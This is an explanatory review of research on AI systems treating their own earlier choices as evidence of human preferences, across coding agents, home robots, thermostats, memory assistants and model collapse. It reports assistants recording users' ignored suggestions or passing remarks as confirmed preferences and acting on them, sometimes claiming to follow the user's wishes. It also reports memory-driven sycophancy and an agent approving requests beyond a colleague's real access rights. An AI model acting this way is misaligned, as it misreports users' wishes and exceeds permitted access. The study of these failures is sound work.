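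In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that project maintainers often reject working code from agents because it ignores local conventions or rebuilds tools that the project already has. They had an agent attempt past changes to a project, compare each attempt with the version that experts approved, and write guidance for itself from the differences. In the most successful of four set-ups, the overlap between the files the agent edited and those the experts had edited rose from 61% to 80%, and the agent's changes went from 159% longer than the experts' to 69% longer. The test covered only seven tasks in one project, and in another set-up the overlap did not improve.

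Agents can also follow precedent too little. Constantin (2026), in *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*, reports that the software company DesignVerse found unmanaged agents working on older systems used firms' own code less than 60% of the time. DesignVerse has a commercial interest in the problem, and reusing a company's tools is not quite the same as imitating its style. Still, an agent that distrusted all machine-written code would probably reuse even less of a firm's code.

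These are good reasons for an agent to match the code around it, but they are not reasons to conclude that Alice likes numeric IDs. When she starts a new app, there is no existing code to match. An agent that understood the old format as a convention would reconsider it or ask her, while one that had recorded it as her preference would carry it over. The same mistake could lead an agent to protect the format during a redesign, when Alice would happily have dropped it. Consistency also doesn't justify repeating a security flaw, since a second vulnerability is worse than a fix that doesn't match the surrounding code.

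Li and colleagues' approach also depends on where the examples come from. Domain experts had reviewed and approved every change in the project's history, so it was good evidence of what those experts wanted. Li and colleagues warn that agents learning from their own past attempts without expert supervision are prone to self-reinforcing errors. The more of a project's history agents write, the more its value as evidence depends on how closely people review the agents' work.

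### Does approval make it a human choice?

Many people review machine-written code closely. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied data from 718 companies and found that after a company adopts coding agents, reviews take longer and a larger share of changes need revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. When code passes such a review, people have checked and accepted it before any later agent reads it.

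That filter has gaps. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites research finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does happen. People often steer the agent without independently checking the code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. It would have no reason to flag a number where Alice might have preferred text.

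A human reviewer may not object either. Like Alice leaving the thermostat at 21 degrees, a reviewer who approves a change found nothing in it bad enough to send back. A change of several hundred lines may contain dozens of small choices, and one click approves them all. The approval is reasonable evidence that the feature does what the team wanted but weak evidence about any one of those choices.

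### Experiments that would settle more

In both studies the researchers chose which patterns the existing code would contain, and neither study varied whether a human or an AI was named as its author. A direct test would give agents two projects with identical code but different histories, one crediting a pattern to a senior developer and the other crediting it to an earlier agent, perhaps using Agent Trace, a format for recording which code an AI wrote. Agents aiming only for consistency might follow the pattern equally often in both projects. The experimenters could then ask each agent to start a new project for the same team. If agents carried over the earlier agent's pattern as often as the developer's, that would be much stronger evidence that they mistake an agent's choices for what people want.

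*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) compares how AI reviewers respond to changes written by different agents. It observes real projects, where different agents also write different code, so it cannot isolate the effect of the author's name. Authorship is also hard to establish in real projects because, as *Agent or Human?* (2026) explains, a "human" label may mean only that nobody found an agent's signature.

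Sun and colleagues tested a single step and left the long-term development of codebases to future work. They did find that agents told to follow the existing style were more strongly affected by five neighbours than by one, which is consistent with copied flaws making further copying more likely. Benchmarks such as SWE-EVO and SWE-Milestone already give agents long sequences of changes, but Zhu and colleagues note that such work tests whether the changes succeed and stay maintainable, not which of several acceptable options the agent picks.

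The trials by Zhu and colleagues allow a rough guess at the result of a longer experiment. If each new feature independently had a 1 in 360 chance of breaking a uniform pattern, the chance that 100 new features would all match it would be about three in four. This assumes that the instructions always say to follow existing conventions and that no person intervenes. In a real project, developers also rewrite old code, and new models may have different defaults. Measuring how often either leads to an inherited pattern being replaced would require following a project through many changes.

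## What happens when home devices and assistants learn from their own settings and notes?

Researchers can make identical copies of a codebase but not of a home, so there is less evidence from homes than from software. Studies of tidying robots and thermostats cover parts of the loop in which a device changes its surroundings and then treats them as evidence of what people want. Studies of personal assistants cover more of the loop, because an assistant writes notes about its user in one session and reads them in the next.

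### Reading another robot's shelves

Ramachandruni and Chernova used the household arrangements they had collected to build a benchmark called PARSEC, which tests whether a tidying robot can put things where a particular person would. Each participant had arranged six sets of objects in one space. For each test, the researchers removed some or all of the objects from one of these layouts. A program then had to put them back, guided by the objects still on the shelves, some of the person's other layouts, or both.

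| Program | Evidence it used | Objects placed where the person had put them |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Current layout and other layouts | 59% |
| APRICOT (without questions to the user) | Current layout and other layouts | 53% |
| TidyBot-Random | One other layout | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current layout | 37%, or 31% in unfamiliar types of space |

The table probably understates how useful the current layout is. Some tests began with empty shelves, so ConSOR had no existing layout to use, while the other three programs could use GPT-4's general knowledge of where things belong. In spaces that already held eight or more objects, ConSOR made about as many errors as TidyBot-Random.

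People made every layout in PARSEC, so it does not test what these programs would learn in a home that a robot had already tidied, but the programs' design does suggest what would happen. The "other layouts" show finished arrangements without showing who put things away, so they count as the owner's only because nobody else touched the shelves. If an earlier robot tidied Alice's kitchen every night, both kinds of evidence would mostly reflect that robot's work, and a new robot would learn the earlier robot's system and mistake it for Alice's preferences.

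That system would include the old robot's errors. Even the best program put about four in ten objects somewhere other than where the person had put them. Some of these placements were probably acceptable. When 108 raters ranked four programs' layouts by how well they fitted a participant's habits, few of the differences were significant. Ramachandruni and Chernova take this as a sign that people tolerate reasonable variation. This tolerance would make small errors more likely to persist, as with Alice's heating.

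Ramachandruni and Chernova also found that stray objects, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, could mislead ContextSortLM, and they plan to make it ignore such outliers. This would help with accidental placements but not with a robot's own placements, which are consistent. If a robot has put ten mugs on the right and Alice moves one to the left, hers is the outlier, and the program would ignore the best evidence of where she wants them.

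### When someone turns the dial

A thermostat's log can show which settings came from the person. In *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, Kane and Sharma (2019) used records that about 27,000 households had donated through the thermostat maker ecobee. They labelled a change in the target temperature as manual if the occupant made it, and as programmed if it came from a schedule or from a feature that detects whether anyone is home. Most of the analysis covered 1,410 homes whose owners reported living alone, so there was no need to work out who had made each manual change.

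A programmed setting is hard to interpret because Alice may have chosen the schedule carefully or may never have changed the one that came with the device. A manual change is clearer evidence because someone disliked the temperature enough to act. The average occupant made 0.9 manual changes a day. Occupants tend to correct large errors sooner. Half of the 2°F (1.1°C) corrections came within about 30 minutes of the previous change, and half of the 8°F (4.4°C) corrections came within 15 to 18 minutes.

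But the new setting is not always what the person wants. More than half of the manual changes replaced the occupant's own earlier setting, not one the thermostat had chosen. About a fifth of users made several more changes in a row after the first. Kane and Sharma suggest that many of these people think a thermostat works like a valve and that turning it further heats the room faster. If Alice wants 21 degrees quickly and turns the dial to 25, a system that learns 25 will be four degrees too high. The last change in a series is probably a better guide to the temperature a person wants than the first.

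Manual changes also give no information about people who never make them. Kane and Sharma excluded homes with fewer than ten manual changes. That was reasonable in a study of overrides, but their results can't show whether people in those homes were comfortable, put up with the temperature or could not work the thermostat. The half-hour figure likewise describes only people who made changes.

In a trial they cite, an electricity company in Massachusetts remotely reduced customers' energy use at times of peak demand. About 10% of participants overrode the controls or opted out when this lasted three hours, and up to 30% did so when it lasted eight. A system that took three hours without an objection as approval would have misjudged some of the people who objected to the longer event. Even after eight hours, the majority who did nothing may have been out, or willing to put up with it for one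 day. As with the tolerance band described earlier, their inaction shows only that the setting was bearable.

A home system designed to minimise overrides can change the behaviour it learns from. Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021), in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, simulated a home that lost a point whenever its occupant changed the temperature or humidity. The occupant, also a program, had already learned to switch between resting, watching television and exercising while keeping itself comfortable. The home then learned the occupant's preferences for each activity. When the two ran together, the occupant sometimes switched activities more often and took longer to adjust the settings. A log from this home would therefore record behaviour that the home had helped to cause. The scoring rule would also give the home a perfect score if the occupant gave up on the controls.

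These three studies make the error plausible in homes. But none of them followed a real home while one system's choices became the next system's evidence, so they do not show how often the error occurs there or whether it fades.

### What an assistant writes down

Personal assistants can go through the same steps much faster. Many now save notes about their users, and a new session treats these notes as background knowledge. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an assistant saves a questionable claim by its user. Their Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark contains 1,600 tasks, which they ran with sixteen models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. (Sycophancy means agreeing with a user at the expense of good judgement.)

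Each task has two conversations. After the first, Mao and colleagues wipe the conversation but leave any notes the agent chose to save. In one example, the user first insists that nobody should ever discard belongings and advocates a method called Sentimental Archiving. In the second conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients and doesn't mention the method. The agent had saved a note that the user preferred Sentimental Archiving, so it told the clients to catalogue every item.

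A separate model scored the later answers on four faults, such as siding with the claim or treating it as fact. On average, each fault appeared in at least one of the three later answers in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The second figure is well above zero because an agent can side with the user without having seen the claim.

The agents chose what to save, so they may have saved claims they were already inclined to accept. That probably explains only a small part of the gap, which was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task and 25.3 points when they compared runs of the same model and framework. The notes also influenced answers on unrelated subjects, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports a similar rise in sycophantic failures, from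 19.3% without memory to roughly 37.5–44.9% with it.

### How a remark gains authority

In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded a claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by saving a passing opinion as a stable preference, a background fact or a procedure for future use. In 25.0% of runs, the agent left out that the claim came from the user. When both frameworks saved the same opinion, Hermes-Agent kept it as a one-line note about the user, while OpenClaw rewrote it as part of the user's background and philosophy. Later answers were most likely to agree with claims that had gained authority when they were recorded.

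These percentages are shares of all runs, not of saved notes. They also seem to include runs that the benchmark did not count as saved, since when agents agreed to remember or apply a claim, 75.2% of runs showed an increase in authority but only 68.6% counted as saved. The proportion of saved notes that overstated the claim is therefore unclear.

In four model families, the latest generation failed less often than its predecessors. It failed in 16.8% of runs without a saved claim and 40.8% with one, compared with 47.3% and 75.9% for the older models. The newer models also saved claims less often. Saving a claim raised the failure rate by 24.0 percentage points for the newer models and 28.6 for the older ones. The rate grew by a larger factor for the newer models (2.4 compared with 1.6), mainly because they started from a lower rate.

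Mao and colleagues tried four remedies, all with the model MiniMax-M3. They applied three of them after the first conversation. The table shows how often later answers on the same subject failed.

| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
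| The agent receives an instruction to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Correcting the note worked better than taking back the claim, even though about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards. The agents may have added the correction beside the claim instead of deleting the claim. Treating every note as unverified had the largest effect, but it would presumably also reduce the influence of correct notes, and Mao and colleagues do not establish how much useful personalisation would survive.

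The fourth remedy was a strong instruction, given before the agent wrote anything, not to save the claim. Across all tasks, it cut the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3% with Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 29.9% with OpenClaw. These rates were about the same as when the agent saved nothing. Agents still saved the claim in around 14% of runs, so the instruction may also have made them more cautious about what they wrote. A milder warning reduced failures less.

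In this benchmark, the claim always comes from the user. The results show how a note can turn weak evidence into strong evidence, but not how an assistant might mistake its own choice for the user's.

### Doubt is easier to lose than the source

Commercial memory software can store a remark as more certain than it was, even when the speaker isn't insisting on it. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract "facts" from conversations. In one test, somebody mentioned in passing that a colleague had become an administrator, which was true at the time. The colleague later lost that status, but the conversation didn't mention this. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact in all four sessions. With mem0, an agent that relied on the stored fact approved 11 of 16 requests that exceeded the colleague's actual access rights. With LangMem, it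 approved 12 of 16. When the conversation included the change, the agent approved none. A simpler memory that kept people's exact words preserved their tentative phrasing.

Kwon then varied the wording of a false statement about someone's access rights to see what made agents trust it. Five models each approved 81% of requests when it was stated as fact. Attributing it to a user made a large difference to only one model, whose rate fell to 47%. Adding "probably" reduced the rate to between 0% and 40%. Restoring the speaker's doubt may therefore help more than restoring a missing source. Most of these models are old, and the experiment was small and artificial.

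### When the assistant supplies the preference

Some notes go beyond what the user said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about real users. In 96% of cases, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. A model that compared the memories with the conversations rated 77% as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a fair guess, but the person might have been choosing music for a friend. Some of the "unsupported" memories may have come from uploaded files that the rating model could not see.

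Dash and colleagues also suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. The overlap in wording between a memory and the user's record rose from 70% to 84% when they added material from the user's past conversations to the record. Such influence would be an early sign of the loop in a widely used product. But the evidence is weak, because a longer record contains more words to match and people often return to the same subjects.

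*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) gives a more controlled example of how far an assistant can stretch a remark. During a chat about something like organising a garage or planning a menu, a simulated user mentions getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models then wrote their own notes on the chat, and recorded this as a trait of the user in 78–100% of episodes. GPT-6 Luna also added a reminder to use gentle, reassuring language. With such notes in memory, four of the five models left important information out of answers on unrelated topics 5 to 14 percentage points more often, and they seldom mentioned the omission. Part of the increase came from having had an earlier chat at all. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear effect, of 8 points.

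In these examples, the user at least said something relevant. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied suggestions that came entirely from the assistant. In each of its 160 scenarios, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user agrees in one version of the history and changes the subject in another. When a relevant request arrives weeks or months later, the assistant should act on the arrangement in the first case and ask in the second.

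In one scenario, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem stored a preference for author-narrated audiobooks anyway, and gave as an example a memoir the user had supposedly chosen. When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four models tested bought the author-narrated version without asking, and one wrote that it was following the user's preference.

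Chen and colleagues found that this misattribution was common in the memories of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each running on two models.

| Agent and model | Accepted suggestions kept | Ignored suggestions kept | Kept ignored suggestions recorded as confirmed or as facts about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 89% | 65% | 97% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 62% | 22% | 86% |
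| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 41% | 98% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 28% | 29% | 100% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all ignored suggestions that were recorded this way, which ranges from 19% to 63%. OpenJarvis kept ignored suggestions about as often as accepted ones.

The effect on behaviour was smaller and less consistent. Turning memory on made the two agents 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out an ignored suggestion, partly because it made them more likely to act in general. A separate comparison, using four other memory systems, isolated the effect of the suggestion itself. Models were 9 to 38 percentage points more likely to take an action if they had suggested it and the user had ignored them than if they had never suggested it.

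Even with the whole conversation available, the four models handled both versions of a scenario correctly in only 3% to 14% of cases. They did better when the memory stated whether the user had accepted a proposal, so Chen and colleagues added a ledger of who had proposed what and how the user responded. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory that labels each entry as the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said.

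Such labels may help partly because language models are poor at recognising their own contributions after a delay. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families word pairs in which either the user or the model had supplied the second word. Asked immediately, the models always recognised their own words. After a longer series of pairs, and without feedback, they recognised only 38% of their own words but 76% of the user's, so most of their errors were crediting the user with words they had written. The models are small or old by current standards, and remembering a single word is simpler than remembering a suggestion.

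Chen and colleagues used invented conversations and simulated purchases, and they stopped after one later request. In a real account, the second audiobook would join the user's purchase history, where another assistant could treat it as independent evidence of the same preference. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the error would grow this way.

Real users leave many suggestions unanswered. In a sample of English-language ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found 395 cases in which the assistant proposed how it would proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7% of these proposals without conditions and ignored 24%. They went along with another 41% without saying so, for example by asking for the next step. Going along in this way may be consent to the task at hand, but it is weak evidence of a lasting preference.

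Memory systems differed greatly in how they treated these responses. Among the suggestions that LangMem kept, it recorded 84% as general preferences when the user had explicitly agreed, 79% when the user had merely gone along and 77% when the user had ignored them. The corresponding figures for another system, MemOS, were 57%, 5% and 2%. An assistant can therefore keep notes without routinely turning its own suggestions into the user's preferences, although MemOS also failed to record many suggestions that users had accepted as general preferences.

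## Is this the same problem as model collapse?

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on earlier models' outputs. The loop is much like the one in Alice's kitchen, and both get worse as independent human input runs out. But they damage different things, and a remedy for one does not always help the other.

### How rare cases disappear

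Suppose two of 100 kitchen photographs show mugs hanging on hooks. A model learns this proportion exactly and generates 100 new photographs, and the next model trains on those alone. Each new photograph has a 2% chance of showing hooks, so there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of them does. In that case the second model will never produce hooks, and neither will any model after it.

If one photograph shows hooks, the second model learns a share of 1%, and the chance of losing hooks in the next round rises to 37%. If three show them, the chance falls to 5%. The share changes randomly from round to round, but it can't recover from zero. After five rounds, hooks have vanished in about half of these chains, and after ten rounds in about 70%.

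*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that a chain like this eventually produces only one kind of item. The chance that a given kind survives equals its original share, so hooks have a 98% chance of vanishing and a 2% chance of taking over every photograph. Finite sampling is the main source of error, but a model may also be too simple to represent the data, or the training procedure may not find the best fit. Each generation is trained on its predecessor's errors as if they were accurate data, then adds its own.

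They also tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, by training each generation on text from the one before. The output of later generations included more text that the original model was likely to produce, and some that it would never have produced. Performance fell when they discarded the original data, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it.

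### Keeping the old data

Much of the early research assumed that each model's output replaces all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested adding the output to the earlier data instead. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. The error rose from one generation to the next in every configuration when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Purely synthetic datasets of the same growing size still made the models worse, though more slowly than replacement did, so the larger amount of data explains only part of the difference.

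They explain the difference with a series of simple linear models. The table shows the approximate squared error that their formulas imply, as a multiple of the first model's.

| Training data for each new model | After 10 models | After 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest synthetic data | 10 | 100 |
| Only the latest synthetic data, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all synthetic data so far | 1.5 | 1.6 |

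When data accumulate, the second model's new batch is half of its training data, so only half of that batch's sampling error gets through. A third of the next batch's error gets through, then a quarter. Accumulation does not correct the first model's error, which stays at full strength in every later model because all of the synthetic data descend from it. Squared, the contributions are therefore 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their total never exceeds 1.65 however long the series runs.

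Accumulating data may not preserve rare details either. In a test with photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost features such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language test, so that test shows the value of keeping the starting data, whoever produced it.

### The debate in 2026

Some of the disagreement since then has been about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. For example, one image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic forecasts depend on developers deleting all their old data, which they consider unrealistic, but that the loss of rare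 cases is a real threat. Two of the four researchers also worked on the accumulation study, so their assessment of it is not independent.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally stay worse than models trained on real data alone, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Its comparison keeps the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic item replaces a real one. This finding is compatible with the accumulation result, since an error can stop growing and still be larger than it would have been with only real data.

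By 2026, the main open question was how much outside data a loop needs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives real human data as the standard remedy. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that more is needed than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that small fixed proportions are not enough. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list early warning signs: common words become more likely, variety falls, and performance on rare subjects gets worse. They describe collapse as generally irreversible, which is true of a chain that has lost its original data, but a developer who kept that data can go back and train on it.

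Synthetic data have become more important in the later stages of training. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) lets models learn from instructions they wrote themselves and, as is common, uses a stronger outside model to check the answers.

### When people choose among the outputs

This loop is closest to preference inference when a person selects among the model's outputs. For example, an image generator offers several pictures, the user posts one online, and a later model trains on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if people select according to a fixed reward function, repeated retraining maximises the expected reward. Their selections then train the model on their preferences, even if nobody intended it.

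A model that maximises a reward may not give people what they want in the proportions they want it. Suppose that when Alice sees a landscape and a portrait, she keeps the landscape 60% of the time. The first model produces equal numbers of each, and every later model trains on her choices from random pairs. Landscapes rise to 55% of the output after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. Alice would choose a portrait over a landscape 40% of the time, but the model has almost stopped producing portraits. Selection causes this loss, and a larger sample would not prevent it.

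The selections may also be malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data does not protect a model against them.

### When preferences move too

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, by Wei, Xie and colleagues, drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. Each round of their model has three steps.

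1. **Selection.** The current model generates several candidates and a person keeps one. The reward for item x is r(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) describes the item's features and w describes how much the person currently likes each feature. As in RLSP, the chance of keeping an item rises exponentially with its reward, and a number τ (tau) sets how sharply people discriminate.
2. **Retraining.** The next model trains on a mixture of selected outputs and reference data from outside the loop:

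   pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × pₜ(x) × Hₜ(x)

   Here p is the share of output that each item makes up, and η (eta) is the synthetic share of the training data, like *a* in the thermostat model. H is above 1 for items that people keep more often than chance would predict and below 1 for the others.
3. **Drift.** People's preferences move a little towards what the new model produces:

   wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) × wₜ + β × (average features of pₜ₊₁)

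   A number β (beta) sets how fast they move. If w becomes longer than 1, the model shortens it to 1.

With purely synthetic data (η = 1), the effect of selection compounds. If people choose among many candidates with τ = 5, and one item's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of the first item's frequency to the second's grows by a factor of 2.7 each round and about 148 over five rounds.

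Wei and colleagues prove that each item is then a possible end point, where the model produces only that item and people's preferences match it. A system with ten kinds of picture has ten such end points, and the starting conditions determine which one it reaches. The proof that a particular item takes over covers only cases where it already makes up more than half of the output and people already lean strongly towards it. If two items have identical features, selection cannot favour either one, so a mixture of the two can last.

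With enough reference data, however, the system has only one end point, which it approaches from any starting position. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, the published formula guarantees a single end point only if synthetic data make up less than one ten-billionth of the training set. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a worst case, and their experiments suggest that far less reference data is enough.

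The experiment used an image generator and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. A program simulated the user. It began with a preference for aeroplanes and selected half of 10,000 generated pictures in each of 20 rounds.

| Synthetic share of the training data | Result |
|---|---|
| 100% | Aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% |
| 50% | Aeroplanes settled at around 50% |
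| 20% | Aeroplanes stayed below 50%, and every other class stayed above 8% |
| 10% | All classes stayed close to equal |

When the simulated user started with a preference for cats, training on purely synthetic data produced mostly cats, while training with 90% reference data again kept the classes nearly equal. A language model that wrote news items showed the same pattern. After ten rounds of training on purely synthetic data, more than 90% of its output was about sport.

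These experiments involved no real people, and they are better evidence about selection than about changing preferences. With β at 0.01, preferences could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds, and aeroplanes were the favourite from the start. The result is therefore close to what fixed preferences would produce. When preferences adapted faster, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because the user's preferences also drifted towards the other classes the model was still producing.

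Reference data can preserve variety without preserving anyone's original wishes. Because the third step pulls preferences towards the model's output and never back towards where they started, people's preferences at the single end point equal the average features of that output, whatever they wanted at the start. The end point depends on what the reference data contain, so whoever chooses the data also influences what people come to want.

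That gives designers some control. Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% of the output or more. When the reference data had equal numbers of every class, a 50% share was too little, but 80% was enough. When those four classes made up almost all of the reference data, a 33% share was enough. This works only for wishes that somebody has already thought to protect.

### When several models share data

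Adding more human selections can also make a model worse at satisfying its own users. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train partly on each other's output. In their image experiment, the first model's simulated users preferred warm colours and the second's preferred cool ones. The researchers added 2,000 selected pictures to the 8,000 that the first model trained on in each round.

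The extra selections improved the warm model's score with its own users as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. Above that share, they lowered the score. The additional pictures still resulted from human-style choices, but too many of them reflected the preferences of the cool model's users. A developer who knew only that people had selected the pictures would have expected the score to improve.

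Zhang, Wei and Zhang also give an algebraic example in which selection helps directly but feedback reverses the effect. A text model writes captions for an image model, and the images influence later captions. Selection directly improves the captions by 1 unit on the trait users care about and lowers a second trait by 1. The fall in the second trait then lowers the first by 1.5 through its effect on the image model, for a net loss of 0.5. But under the paper's update rule, these two models would move ever further from the point at which the calculation applies. The colour experiment is better evidence because both of its models stabilised.

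### Where the comparison breaks down

Rare wishes can get lost through both model collapse and misattribution. When each model in a chain is trained on the previous one's output, later models stop generating kitchens with hooks. Similarly, a tidying robot that ignores outliers would disregard the one mug Alice hung on a hook. The narrowing of topics in the WildChat conversations would fit either problem.

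But a collapsed model is wrong about its data, since real kitchens have hooks and its photographs do not. Robot two counts the mugs correctly but is wrong about who put them there, and so about what Alice wants. A larger sample reduces the error that starts a collapse, but each additional mug makes robot two more confident in its mistake.

Misattribution can also happen in a single step. Collapse requires at least one model to train on another's output, and it usually builds up over several rounds. Robot two makes this mistake the first time it looks in the cupboard, and the coding agents and personal assistants picked up earlier choices from files and notes without being retrained.

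Accumulation is harder in the physical world. A data centre can keep the original photographs beside the new ones, but when a robot moves a mug, the new arrangement replaces the old. A codebase with a full history is closer to accumulation, but the calculation by Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggests that even a complete history helps little if a machine wrote the first file.

Reference data also have to be more specific than they do for preventing model collapse. Photographs of anyone's kitchen can give a model examples of hooks, and other people's cupboards can supply a sensible first guess about where Alice wants her mugs, but only evidence from Alice can show whether that guess is right. An outside model used to check answers can verify a sum, but it has no more information about Alice's shelves than robot two has.

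### When AI answers for people

The two problems overlap in data about human preferences. Developers often pay people to compare pairs of chatbot answers, then use the choices to train a reward function. If a worker passes the task to a chatbot, the dataset records a machine's choice as a person's. This misattribution happens in one step, but it becomes a loop if the next model trains on the result.

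*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tests a way to find unreliable workers in such data, including a set of answer comparisons. It simulates the mixture of good and bad workers, so it does not show how common the problem is. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preference data that people and AI systems openly labelled together, and reports that this worked better than human labelling alone, especially for questions with checkable answers. But different language models showed strong biases of their own. An AI label is more useful for judging whether some code works than for judging which of two poems Alice would enjoy.

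Surveys provide better evidence of undisclosed use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked people in July and August 2025 how drone operators should handle their data. In the standard version of the survey, they suspected AI use by 8% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They relied on copy-and-paste patterns and participants' admissions, so they could not be certain about any individual.

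Only 11.1% of the suspected AI answers included a request for operators to delete the participant's data, compared with 29.6% of the other answers. If 83.7% of a survey's answers were like the suspected AI ones, demand for deletion would appear to be about 14%, roughly half its level among the other answers. The suspected answers were also more alike, which is the loss of variety that model collapse researchers warn about. In multiple-choice questions, suspected AI users were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. This may be because they clicked at random, since they also failed a reading check more often.

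In a larger and more recent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same tests to 211 people in person and to respondents on seven online platforms. The share who failed at least one of the five most effective tests was 2.4% in person and ranged online from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Mechanical Turk. Some of these failures probably came from people who pasted text or looked up answers, but the tests may also miss people who use AI only to improve their own replies.

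Different measures can give very different results for the same platform. In a pilot on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, far more than the 6% who failed the tests. But copying a phrase is weak evidence that AI wrote the answer. Xu and Malkin treated copying or pasting as suspicious only when people did it repeatedly or pasted longer passages from elsewhere.

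Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also found that the suspect answers could change a survey's conclusion. Respondents who failed the tests thought it was more ethical to use AI to complete surveys (an average rating of 2.47) than those who passed (1.04). The full Mechanical Turk sample averaged 2.33, far above the in-person group's 0.86. Removing the suspect answers lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

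None of these studies trained a model on the contaminated answers, so they do not measure how much the contamination would harm a preference dataset. But they show that data from people's accounts may not be reference data. Suppose a developer mixes equal amounts of synthetic data and survey answers, and 41% of the survey answers come from AI systems that share the earlier model's errors. The AI-made share is then about 70% instead of the intended 50%, and in the thermostat model an error would take two generations to halve instead of one.

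## If people come to like what the AI chose, is the evidence still false?

Suppose Alice has lived with the first robot's arrangement for two years and would now object if anyone moved her mugs. She has an adapted preference (philosophers usually say "adaptive preference"), a real preference formed in response to the surroundings or options a person was given. A new robot that infers she wants the mugs kept where they are is correct.

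Alice's objection shows that she is attached to the arrangement, which the mugs' position alone could not show, but it doesn't show how far her wish extends. She may have come to like the right-hand shelf, or she may only dislike having to relearn where things are. When she moves house, the mugs should go on the right again if she likes that side, but if she only dislikes disruption, any shelf will do as long as the mugs stay there.

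Even a robot that understood the wish perfectly would need to know how much the wish should count, since a machine's choice produced it. Philosophers have given three main answers.

### Her present wish is what counts

On one view, it doesn't matter where a wish came from. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, calls the political version "subjective welfarism", which holds that all existing preferences are on a par and that social choices should add them up. She rejects it but credits its supporters with respecting people's actual choices and being reluctant to impose anything alien on them.

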